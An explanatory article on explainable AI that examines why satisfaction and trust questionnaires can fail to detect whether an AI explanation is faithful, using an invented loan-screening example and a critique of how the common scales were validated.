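# Why satisfaction and trust questionnaires can miss whether an AI explanation is faithful

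## What is the difference between a satisfying explanation and a faithful one?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning they compute decisions from so many learned numbers that nobody can find the reason by reading them. Researchers therefore build methods that produce explanations, and often evaluate those explanations by asking people about them. Participants see the system and its explanations, then fill in a questionnaire about how satisfied they are, how well they feel they understand the system and how much they trust it. Self-report is the usual measure of trust, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of such studies. Researchers can instead check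 the explanation against the model itself, and the two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

In an invented example, a bank screens loan applications with a model that has learned to reject everyone from one postcode district and accept everyone else. The model rejects a woman who lives in the district and earns £22,000 a year. One explanation gives her low income as the reason, and another gives her postcode. Only the postcode explanation is true, because the model would have rejected her on any salary.

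Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. The postcode explanation is clearly the more faithful one. Plausibility is how convincing and sensible an explanation seems to a person, whatever the model did. The income explanation is probably more plausible, because most people expect a bank to look at income, while rejection by postcode sounds arbitrary or even unfair. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that an explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about a prediction, even if the prediction is wrong. The bank could also write that it declined the application because the application did not meet its criteria. This is called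 a placebic explanation because it has the form of a reason but adds no information.

An explanation can be satisfying but unfaithful even when nobody intends to deceive. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which track the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the reader. Simplification alone makes an explanation persuasive in this sense. In Herman's example, a researcher cuts a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can follow it, which leaves out whatever the lower thirty levels did. Sometimes that is a sensible trade. It is much harder to defend where the law requires a decision-maker to give its reasons, because the stated reasons have to be the actual basis of the decision, as *Navigating Disagreement Among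 Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues.

The questionnaires measure things other than faithfulness. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. This overlaps almost completely with perceived understanding, which is a person's own report of how well she understands the system, as opposed to what she can show in a test. The rejected applicant could read the income letter and honestly give high marks for both satisfaction and perceived understanding. The letter gives her a reason that fits what she knows about banks, and it tells her to earn more, although that advice is useless to her.

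Trust and reliance are different things for a loan officer who sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, follow an older definition of trust as an attitude, the belief that the system will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, in this case whether the officer follows the advice. Trust can be measured with a rating scale, but measuring reliance requires observing what people do. One behavioural measure, weight of advice, records how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the system's. If the officer first puts the chance of default at 10%, sees the model's 30% and settles on 25%, she has moved three quarters of the way.

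Researchers have not always distinguished trusting a system from relying on it. Scharowski and colleagues describe two experiments that both claimed to measure trust, although one counted how often people followed the machine's prediction and the other used a survey scale. Neither method measures whether people were right to follow the prediction. That requires measuring appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

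The last basic term is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's outputs, usually after seeing explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two tests of it. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. Suppose the applicant's salary rose to £60,000 and her address stayed the same. An officer who had read the income explanation would wrongly predict acceptance, while one who had read the postcode explanation would correctly predict rejection.

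### How a false explanation comes about

The bank could send the income letter without anyone lying. Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate step produces them for a model's output, and that step may misdescribe the model. A common method is to fit a simple, readable rule to the black box's decisions. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the model rejects the 200 who live in the district and accepts the other 800. Of the 200, 180 earn under £25,000; of the 800, 40 do. The rule "reject anyone under £25,000" then agrees with the model on 180 rejections and 760 acceptances, or 94% of all cases. A program that searched for readable rules without access to the postcode column could return this one, and it would look like a good explanation if judged by how often it matched the model's outputs.

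Simulatability tests can miss the same error. Someone who believed the income rule would also score 94% in a forward simulation test on ordinary applicants. The error would show up only on the 60 people whose income and postcode imply different decisions, so the result depends heavily on which cases the experimenter picks.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that an explanation model can behave almost identically to a black box and still use completely different features. It adds that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) traces the problem to correlated variables and gives a real but disputed example, COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear explanation model to COMPAS in which race was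 important. The paper counters that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way, and that the evidence that it depends on race disappears once one allows for this. If that is right, the error was the opposite of the bank's, because the explanation attributed the score to a sensitive feature that the model may not have needed.

Closer agreement between the explanation and the model does not necessarily fix this. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) define fidelity as one minus the expected disagreement between the explanation's outputs and the model's, which is narrower than faithfulness as defined above. They prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still lead users to accept a model they would reject if they saw which features it used. This can happen when users object to a feature that can be reconstructed from the others. In the loan case, if every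 low earner lived in the district and nobody else did, the income rule would match the model on every applicant and still give the wrong reason.

Post-hoc explanations in words carry a further risk. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which an extra component, trained on examples of explanatory text, writes a reason. This training rewards plausible text but doesn't ensure that the explanation is faithful.

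Feature attribution, probably the most familiar format, scores each part of the input by its importance for the output, often as a heatmap over an image or a passage of text. LIME and SHAP are well-known methods. For the applicant, an attribution might give postcode 0.9 and income 0.1. Some methods satisfy a condition called completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a reference input,

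$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $x$ is the applicant and $x'$ is the reference. The equation fixes only the total, so scores of 0.1 for postcode and 0.9 for income would satisfy it just as well. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for moderately rich classes of model, such as neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing about how the model behaves. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

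### Checking an explanation without asking anyone

One of the two main ways researchers estimate faithfulness without users is to change or remove the inputs that the explanation marks as important and watch the output. In the loan model, changing the postcode turns the rejection into an acceptance, while changing the income has no effect. For an attribution over many features, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two standard quantities. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top-scoring features, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features. For a faithful attribution, comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency small.

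*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports a typical test of this kind. Masking parts of 30 time series in order of attributed importance degraded the forecasts far faster than masking them in random order, and revealing them in order of importance also restored the forecasts faster. This is evidence that the scores carry information about the model, although random order is a weak baseline.

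Removing a feature is difficult because a model needs some value in every slot. The loan model's training data may not have included blank postcodes, so its output could change more because the input is unusual than because postcodes matter. The second approach avoids this by building synthetic data in which the researcher knows the right answer, then measuring how far the explanation overlaps with it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "right answer": the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. Faithfulness concerns the second. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can score well on synthetic data without using the features the researcher planted. In that case, an explanation that points to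 the planted features is wrong about the model.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two meanings differ. Suppose a disease is associated with blood pressure but not with age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Removing age makes its predictions worse, so an attribution that marks age as important passes the removal test. That result is right if the question is what the model uses, but a doctor who concluded that age is linked to the disease would be mistaken. Even a faithful explanation therefore supports conclusions about the model, but not necessarily about the world.

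Neither approach observes faithfulness directly, and the two can disagree about the same explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg would also stop classifying explanations as either faithful or unfaithful. An explanation that is shorter than the model loses some information, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness, perhaps different ones for different tasks or regions of the input. The loan case is unusually clear-cut.

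### Where questionnaires fit

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the most widely used classification of these methods, which has three kinds of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. In the bank example, the bank's own officers would review applications using the explanations, and the researcher would count how many bad rejections they caught. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task so that members of the public can take part. Functionally-grounded evaluation computes a score without human participants.

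This third kind of evaluation originally relied on stand-ins for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in. Later authors also included tests of faithfulness in this category. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes functionally-grounded evaluation as checking how well the explanation reflects the model.

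Questionnaires mostly belong to Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded category. The most similar experiment on their list is the forced choice, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one, which they describe as a basic test of face validity made quantitative. The category is a little misleading for the present purpose because it also includes forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output. The experimenter can check those predictions against what the model actually did, but has nothing comparable to check a satisfaction rating against. Running the questionnaire in a real bank would make the respondents more realistic but wouldn't change this. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) instead sorts evaluations by the property they measure and puts user satisfaction and user trust under "persuasibility", which seems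 more accurate.

There is still a reasonable argument for caring about satisfaction ratings. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good and satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model of the system, and that a good mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If they are right, a high rating would be indirect evidence that users had learned something true. The first step fails for the applicant with the income letter, who is satisfied but has the wrong picture of the model. One invented applicant can't show how often that happens, so what a high rating implies about the model is an empirical question. For ratings to count as evidence of faithfulness, they would at least have to fall when an explanation becomes less faithful and everything else about it stays the same.

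## What do the questionnaires ask, and how were they validated?

Whether ratings could fall in this way depends partly on the questions. One common questionnaire is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018. In *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) describe the body of work that includes this scale as widely used in user-centred XAI research. Respondents rate eight statements from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"), so totals run from 8 to 40.

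Hoffman and colleagues drew the content from earlier psychological research on explanation and on trust in machines. They identified seven attributes: understandability, a feeling of satisfaction, sufficiency of detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. Faithfulness is not among them, and the statement they wrote for accuracy is about the tool's accuracy, not the explanation's.

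### The eight statements

The table paraphrases each statement and applies it to the rejected loan applicant from the previous section. She receives either a true letter that cites her postcode as the reason or a false one that cites her income.

| Statement, in paraphrase | Would the false letter get a lower mark than the true one? |
|---|---|
| From the explanation, I understand how the tool works. | No. Each letter gives her a reason she can follow, and she cannot look inside the model. |
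| The explanation is satisfying. | Probably not. The income letter is likely to satisfy her more, because she expects a bank to look at income. |
| It has enough detail. | Only if it happens to be shorter. A false letter that quoted an income threshold would beat a true letter of one line. |
| It seems complete. | Probably not. Postcode is the model's whole rule, but a letter that mentions nothing else would look as if something were missing. |
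| It tells me how to use the tool. | Not at first. The income letter tells her to come back with a higher salary. |
| It is useful to my goals. | Not at first, for the same reason. |
| It shows me how accurate the tool is. | Probably not. Neither letter mentions how often the model is right. |
| It lets me judge when to trust the tool and when not to. | Only if she can find out whether her judgement was right. |

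The accuracy statement is about whether the explanation shows how accurate the model is, but it is easy to misread as a question about whether the explanation itself is accurate. If the bank claimed that its model predicts defaults correctly in 94% of cases, the letter would score high on this statement whatever reason it gave for the rejection. A perfectly faithful explanation could score low, because the reason for one decision doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

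The statement about when to trust the tool comes closest to testing faithfulness. A loan officer who believes the income explanation will be suspicious of the model on the wrong applications, so in principle the explanation has failed her. But she reports only whether she feels able to judge when to trust the model, and a false explanation can produce that feeling as easily as a true one. The journal version of the scale, in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), has seven items and omits this statement, although it still lists trustworthiness as an underlying attribute. It also changes "I understand how the tool works" to "I know how the tool works". Two studies that cite the Explanation Satisfaction Scale may therefore have used slightly different questionnaires.

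Ratings of the statements about use and goals could reveal that an explanation is false once the respondent has acted on it. If the applicant found a job at £60,000, reapplied and was rejected again, she would presumably rate the income letter as useless. Hoffman and colleagues intend the scale for people who have already worked with the system, so there is some chance of this happening, depending on how long they have worked with it and whether they see any outcomes. Dodge and Burnett (2020) point out in *Position* that laboratory studies usually have to fit into two hours. In one of their own studies, participants got through only 14 of the AI's decisions in that time.

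### Thirty-five experts and eight volunteers

Validating a questionnaire means collecting evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people to rate each item in a nine-item draft as "essential", "useful but not essential" or "not necessary" for measuring explanation satisfaction. The raters were at a meeting of XAI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Fifteen identified as computer scientists and three as psychologists.

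The standard way to summarise such votes is Lawshe's content validity ratio,

$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2},$$

where $N$ is the number of raters and $n_e$ the number who chose "essential". It runs from −1 to +1 and equals zero when exactly half the raters call the item essential. Suppose 20 of the 35 had called an item essential, 10 had called it useful and 5 unnecessary. The ratio would be (20 − 17.5) / 17.5, or 0.14. Hoffman and colleagues counted the "useful" votes as well, which for the same item gives (30 − 17.5) / 17.5, or 0.71.

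Counting both answers makes a positive ratio much easier to get. If raters chose among the three options at random, two-thirds of their answers would count on average, giving an expected ratio of 0.33. Under Lawshe's rule, the expected ratio would be −0.33.

Hoffman and colleagues report average ratios of 0.43 for raters with doctorates, 0.43 for self-described researchers, 0.57 for a group of others and 0.60 for computer scientists. They quote a critical value of 0.50, which the first two groups did not reach, but argue that with a relatively large sample the results still indicate reasonably high agreement. A larger panel does lower the ratio needed to rule out chance, but the groups at 0.43 were only parts of the panel, and 0.43 is not far above what random answers would have given. In any case, the experts were judging whether the items suited the concept of satisfaction, so even unanimous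 agreement would not have shown whether answers to the questionnaire track faithfulness.

After the vote, the authors dropped the statement that the explanation contains irrelevant details, because many raters found it confusing. It was the only item on which agreement counted against the explanation, so someone who agrees with everything out of politeness now gives the explanation 40 out of 40.

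The paper then reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha measures internal consistency, or how far the answers to different items rise and fall together:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total score. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances, so alpha would be zero. If everyone who marked one item high also marked the rest high, alpha would approach 1.

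The alpha of 0.86 is good by the usual standards, but it is inconsistent with the average correlation between items, which Hoffman and colleagues give as 0.71. For eight items with similar variances, a correlation of 0.71 implies an alpha of about 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of about 0.43. One of the two reported numbers is probably wrong or mislabelled. It is also unclear whose answers went into the calculation. The result comes straight after the experts' votes and before any volunteer had rated an explanation, so it may describe how consistently the experts judged the items, which could be quite different from the consistency of users' ratings.

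An alpha of 0.86 from real users would mean that the total score isn't mostly noise. It would be weak evidence of validity, though, because eight questions that all measured the same pleasant impression of a letter would also have a very high alpha.

The last part of the validation tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, which the researchers call discriminant validity. They used three everyday technologies: cruise control, hurricane forecasting and directions on a mobile phone. A small group of experts wrote explanations they considered good, and the researchers wrote bad ones. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at Hoffman's institute, rated them. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is a very large effect.

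Two of the reported numbers cannot be right as printed. The first is the test statistic, F(1,6) = .455, with a p-value below .08. F is the variation between the two kinds of explanation divided by the leftover variation. A value of 0.455 means the leftover variation was larger, and it gives a p-value of about 0.53. An F of 4.55 would give a p-value of 0.077, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point. Even with that correction, the result misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, and the paper calls it only marginally significant.

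The other is the mean of 42.75, which is higher than the maximum of 40. Nine items would allow 45 points, so the volunteers may have filled in the nine-item draft, although according to the paper they used the scale that came out of the experts' vote. If so, the explanations that the researchers had written to be bad averaged 3.3 per item, which is mild approval on a scale where 3 is neutral.

*Measures for explainable AI* doesn't settle either question. It reports none of these statistics, describes its own evaluations as small-scale and targeted, and says more psychometric research on XAI scales would be valuable.

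### What made the bad explanations bad

Hoffman and colleagues describe the bad texts as sparse, with irrelevant details and some incorrect statements. Any of these faults could have lowered the ratings, so the test did not isolate the effect of the incorrect statements.

The bad accounts also differ from one another. The one about phone directions mostly lacks detail. It says that the phone has really accurate maps, knows where it is and calculates the shortest route. The one about cruise control is full of technical terms such as "bidirectional screw-drive electric motor", and it wrongly claims that the device holds the engine's speed constant rather than the car's. One example of an expert's explanation in the 2023 article is a shorter text with the same magnet on the drive shaft, electric motor and references to engine speed.

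The hurricane pair is much closer to the comparison one would want. In the good text, computers divide the atmosphere into small regions and calculate how wind, pressure and moisture pass between them. In the bad text, computers look up past hurricanes that started in the same place and predict the path that most of them took. The bad text is clear, sensible and about as long as the good one. It describes a method that forecasters could have used, but it is false as a description of the mathematical model in the good text. Lower ratings from the volunteers would have been some evidence that the scale responds to falsehood, but Hoffman and colleagues report only averages across topics, so we can't tell how the volunteers rated this text.

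Even a clear result on hurricanes might not carry over to AI systems, because many people have seen a weather forecast and know roughly that it involves simulation, while the loan applicant has no comparable knowledge of the bank's model.

Later researchers disagree about whether this counts as validation. Wijekoon and colleagues say the scale was evaluated for content, construct and discriminant validity, while a 2026 study that used five of its items described it as not psychometrically validated. The second description seems more accurate, because the volunteer study was small and its reporting contained errors.

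### The Goodness Checklist

Hoffman and colleagues also wrote a separate Explanation Goodness Checklist, meant for researchers who did not build the system. They look at the explanation itself and answer yes or no to each question. According to Dodge and Burnett, users rate satisfaction after working on a task with the system, while researchers can judge goodness at any time and without a task. In practice, the researchers judging goodness are often the system's own designers.

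A question about faithfulness would fit naturally here, since independent researchers could in principle get access to the model. *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, a set of slides by Hoffman (2019), lists "Veridicality or Fidelity" first among the literature's criteria for explanation goodness, ahead of completeness and succinctness. His parallel list for user satisfaction includes usefulness and "instills trust" but not fidelity.

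The checklist has no question about whether the explanation is faithful. Its seven questions cover whether the explanation helps the judge understand the tool, whether it is satisfying, detailed, complete and actionable, and whether it conveys how accurate and how trustworthy the tool is. These are nearly the same as the statements in the satisfaction scale, and *Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges the similarity. A judge who had only the income letter could answer yes to most of the questions. To check whether the letter is faithful, she would need to change the postcode on an application and see what happens to the output, and no question on the checklist requires this.

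Dodge and Burnett describe a fault that researchers could catch but users would rarely encounter. A system from one of their studies predicted whether a person would reoffend and explained each prediction with a count of similar people in the training data. In one example, the system predicted that a person was "likely to reoffend", but only 2 of the 8 matching people in the training data had reoffended. That 25% rate is a reason to doubt the prediction. The contradiction could arise because the explanation was based on a count of similar cases while the classifier worked in some other way.

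Researchers who generated such explanations for an entire test set could plot how often the explanations contradict themselves. Someone who saw only a few would probably see convincing ones. Dodge and Burnett suggest, as a deliberately bad idea, an easy cosmetic fix of reporting only the matching people who did reoffend. The explanation would never contradict itself, but it would leave out more of what the reader needs. They expect most researchers to agree that this makes the explanation worse, and they know of no accepted way to measure how much worse. Users who never saw the missing counts would probably rate the altered version higher.

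### The hypothesis that links satisfaction to trust

The case for collecting satisfaction ratings rests on the hypothesis that satisfying explanations lead to good mental models, which then lead to appropriate trust and better performance. In the 2018 version, instruction gives the user a first mental model of the system, and experience with explanations then refines it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring each stage separately. For mental models, they suggest asking users to predict the system's outputs, draw a diagram of how it works or explain it in their own words.

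Their validation did not test the chain. The volunteers rated texts about cruise control and hurricanes, with no reported measure of what they had learned. By 2023 the team was more cautious. *Measures for explainable AI* calls the original diagram "deficient" as a psychological model and warns that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. It also cites an older experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly or even incorrectly, so the later links in the chain can fail too.

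Neither version specifies how satisfied users should be. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a measure from the threshold for judging it, noting that a 90% success rate would be worrying for carpal tunnel surgery but miraculous for spinal surgery. An average satisfaction of 4.1 out of 5 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Comparing averages within a study can show which explanation users preferred, but there is no agreed passing score.

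### Trust scales

The most frequently used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. They collected words and phrases that people associate with trust and distrust, grouped them statistically, and turned the groups into twelve statements. Five are negative, such as that the system is deceptive or that the respondent is wary of it, and the other seven are positive, such as that the system is dependable. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

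None of the twelve statements mentions an explanation, so an explanation can change the score only by changing what the user thinks of the system. A faithful explanation should sometimes lower the score. An officer who learned that the loan model rejects everyone from one district should find it less dependable, while the false income letter would leave her trust intact. A researcher who assumed that a higher trust score meant a better explanation would therefore choose the false letter.

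Hoffman and colleagues reviewed this scale and several others before recommending their own. They thought four of the Jian scale's negative statements seemed to mean the same thing, and that it was unclear how a machine could have "integrity". Another scale they reviewed, by Madsen and Gregor and also from 2000, includes items on faith, such as confidence that the system's advice is correct even when it is unusual. The more a user overtrusts the system, the higher she scores on that item.

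Their recommended scale has eight items, most of them adapted from a questionnaire on cruise control. Respondents rate whether they feel confident in the tool, feel safe relying on it, are wary of it and like using it for decisions. They also rate whether its outputs are predictable and whether it is reliable, works quickly and outperforms a novice. In the 2023 wording, the reliability item includes being able to count on the tool "to be correct all the time". Almost no system is, so a user with an accurate view of the tool should disagree and lose points.

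Hoffman and colleagues also object that existing trust scales, including their own, treat trust as a fixed state to measure once, at the end of an experiment. They recommend repeating at least some items after individual decisions or explanations. This would show whether trust rises after the system does well and falls after it does badly.

### Re-validating the trust scales for AI

Neither scale had much validation in AI settings until Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested both in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*. An earlier study by three members of the team had used only one low-risk application, real estate valuation, with a system that always behaved well. The 2024 study had 1,485 participants in the United States, who each watched two videos and filled in the scales after each one.

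One video showed a self-driving car and the other a chatbot. Each participant saw one system work well and the other fail. The failures were obvious. The car approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian, and the chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown.

Both scales clearly distinguished the working systems from the failing ones. On Hoffman and colleagues' scale, which runs from 1 to 5, the working chatbot averaged 3.55 and the failing one 1.73. For the car, the averages were 3.14 and 1.65. This is good evidence that the scores respond to performance that people can see. The videos didn't compare explanations, so the study doesn't show whether trust scores respond to faithfulness.

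The researchers also used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether the correlations among the answers fit a proposed structure. Jian, Bisantz and Drury had treated trust and distrust as two ends of one dimension, so a single underlying factor would drive all twelve answers. That structure missed the usual cut-offs on all three indices the researchers used, including a comparative fit index of 0.887 where they wanted at least 0.95. A structure with separate factors for trust and distrust reached 0.952 and met two of the three cut-offs. After the researchers removed two statements, on wariness and on familiarity, the scale still fitted poorly in three of the four combinations of system and behaviour. A single factor fitted the eight-item scale much better.

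Scharowski and colleagues conclude that researchers should report trust and distrust separately when they use the Jian scale. The two scores were strongly but not perfectly opposed, with a correlation of about −0.70. Someone can trust a chatbot to write poems and distrust its scientific references, and a single average would make her look the same as someone who knows nothing about it. They also acknowledge that the separate distrust factor could partly be an effect of wording, because all the distrust items are negatively worded and people sometimes misread or skip over negative wording.

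The Jian scale is internally consistent. In this study, alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items, even though the scale's original structure fit the data poorly. Scharowski and colleagues write that the scale accurately measures something, but it remains unclear whether it measures trust or a related judgement such as perceived trustworthiness.

### Newer scales, and how common ratings are

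The System Causability Scale, which Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020, adapts a standard usability questionnaire to explanations. Its ten items cover matters such as detail, completeness, ease of understanding and whether the explanation arrived in time. According to Wijekoon and colleagues, the scale's validation consists of one small pilot study in medicine.

Wijekoon and colleagues developed the XAI Experience Quality (XEQ) Scale because the older questionnaires suit single explanations better than longer interactions. In their example, a rejected credit applicant asks why, then asks what else would help, how the bank calculated her risk score and what similar people did to get approval. They collected 33 items from earlier instruments: seven from the Goodness Checklist, eight from the satisfaction scale, eight from Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale and ten from the System Causability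 Scale. They wrote seven more about interaction, then merged and trimmed the 40 items to 32. XAI experts then explored three sample interactions with XAI systems, for detecting fractures in X-rays, auditing welfare applications and choosing university courses, before rating the items for relevance and clarity.

This procedure is more careful than the one behind the satisfaction scale, but it starts from largely the same questions. The XEQ dimensions are learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. Learning is the closest to faithfulness, since Wijekoon and colleagues define it as the extent to which the experience develops knowledge or competence. But the user has to judge for herself whether she has gained knowledge, and an applicant who had a long and pleasant conversation about her income would probably say she had learned something.

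Most figures on how common such ratings are concern trust. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate from a 2022 review that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire, and that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report distrust. They also cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of the validated questionnaires they borrow, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Such changes may affect the answers, but researchers rarely check whether they do.

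The evidence on satisfaction questionnaires is less specific. Dodge and Burnett judged in 2020 that most XAI research had evaluated explanations by "explanation satisfaction" methods, but they used that term for almost any evaluation in which users perform a task, including tests where participants predict what an AI will do next. Their judgement therefore covers much more than questionnaires.

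## Why can a rating miss unfaithfulness?

However well researchers word a questionnaire, people can answer it only from what they have seen and what they already believe. In a typical study they see some inputs, the system's outputs and an explanation of each output. Their prior beliefs matter because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes about language models that explain their own answers, plausibility depends on the reader's expertise and background. A rating $R$ is therefore roughly

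$$R = r(e, x, y, b) + \varepsilon,$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input, $y$ the output and $b$ what the respondent believed beforehand. The last term, $\varepsilon$, covers everything else, such as her mood. Faithfulness depends on different things:

$$F = f(e, M),$$

where $M$ is the computation inside the model. $M$ doesn't appear in the first equation, so the model can affect the rating only through the outputs and explanations that the respondent sees.

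### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose one bank uses the loan model from earlier, which rejects everyone from one postcode district, and a second bank uses a model that rejects everyone earning under £25,000 and ignores postcodes. A researcher shows the same 20 applications to two groups of participants, one for each bank. Four applications come from low earners in the district, and both models reject them. The other 16 come from higher earners who live elsewhere, and both models accept them. Both banks explain every rejection with "income too low".

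The two groups see the same thing. If the researcher assigned people at random, the groups also have the same beliefs on average, so their expected ratings are equal whatever the questions are. Yet the explanation is true of the second bank's model and false of the first's. A participant might notice that all four rejected applicants live in one district, but this is equally likely in either group. Recruiting more people would only bring the two average ratings closer together.

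A random choice of applications could also miss every case where the two models disagree. They disagree about 60 of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example. A random draw of 20 would miss all 60 about 29% of the time. A draw of 14, the number of decisions that participants got through in one of Dodge and Burnett's studies, would miss them about 42% of the time. If the draw included any of the 60, the first bank's participants would see at least one decision that didn't fit the explanation, such as an accepted applicant on £18,000.

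Real models can also differ in this way. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film about four accounts of one crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) describes it as two models making similar predictions on the same input while relying on different features. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), studies have found that equally good models often have conflicting feature attributions. But *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) points out that such models may still give different predictions in individual cases, so two models that match on every case in a study are rarer than two with the same overall accuracy.

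The ratings can miss unfaithfulness even if "reasoning" is just a pattern of behaviour and two models that always agree therefore have the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without defending it, and find it behind several tests of faithfulness. The two banks' models agree on the 20 applications in the study but not on all 1,000, so their reasoning would still differ under this assumption.

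### Ratings and faithfulness could still be correlated

Ratings alone can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, but satisfying explanations may still be more likely to be faithful than unsatisfying ones. Suppose 70 out of every 100 explanations were faithful, and users gave high ratings to 80% of the faithful ones and 50% of the rest. Then 56 faithful explanations and 15 unfaithful ones would get high ratings, so a highly rated explanation would have a 79% chance of being faithful, compared with 70% for all explanations.

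The usefulness of a high rating as evidence of faithfulness depends on the mix of explanations being rated. If a new method produced unfaithful explanations that were as appealing as its faithful ones, a high rating would not help us distinguish them, and we could not tell from the ratings that anything had changed.

There is a little evidence of a positive correlation in language models. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) tested six versions of the Gemma 2 model in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. They altered each question so that the answer changed, copied internal values from the original run into the altered run, and recorded how far each value restored the original output. They did this once for the model's answer and once for its written explanation, then compared the two patterns. A close match suggests that the same parts of the model produced the answer and the explanation.

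The versions trained to follow instructions scored higher than the raw ones, with 39 versus 18 out of 100 for the mid-sized model on commonsense questions. The instruction-trained versions also gave more plausible explanations. This is encouraging, but another language model, GPT-4o, rated the plausibility, and six versions of one model make a small sample. A matching pattern also doesn't guarantee that an explanation's content is true.

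*LExT* (2025) compared language models on medical questions and found more mixed results. Llama and Gemma did well on both plausibility and faithfulness, Phi 3.5 and Meditron did badly on both, and at least one other model was plausible without being faithful. Any correlation between plausibility and faithfulness probably depends on which models a study includes.

### When respondents could notice

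Ratings are more informative if respondents can see how the model behaves beyond a fixed set of cases. A loan officer at the first bank who used the model for months would eventually meet some of the 60 applicants for whom the income explanation fails. If she could edit applications, one would be enough to reveal the problem, because changing the postcode would reverse the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same idea to define faithfulness, counting an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. If a user runs a rough version of that test before filling in a questionnaire, the ratings will partly reflect how the model behaves.

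Knowledge of the subject is less reliable, because the model may not decide the way a sensible one would. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a radiologist would probably trust an AI's cancer diagnosis if told that it was based on the tissue she had herself identified as cancerous, even if the AI had actually used something else. Haufe and colleagues also describe the reverse error, in which an expert rejects a correct explanation because the model used a real statistical pattern that experts don't yet know about.

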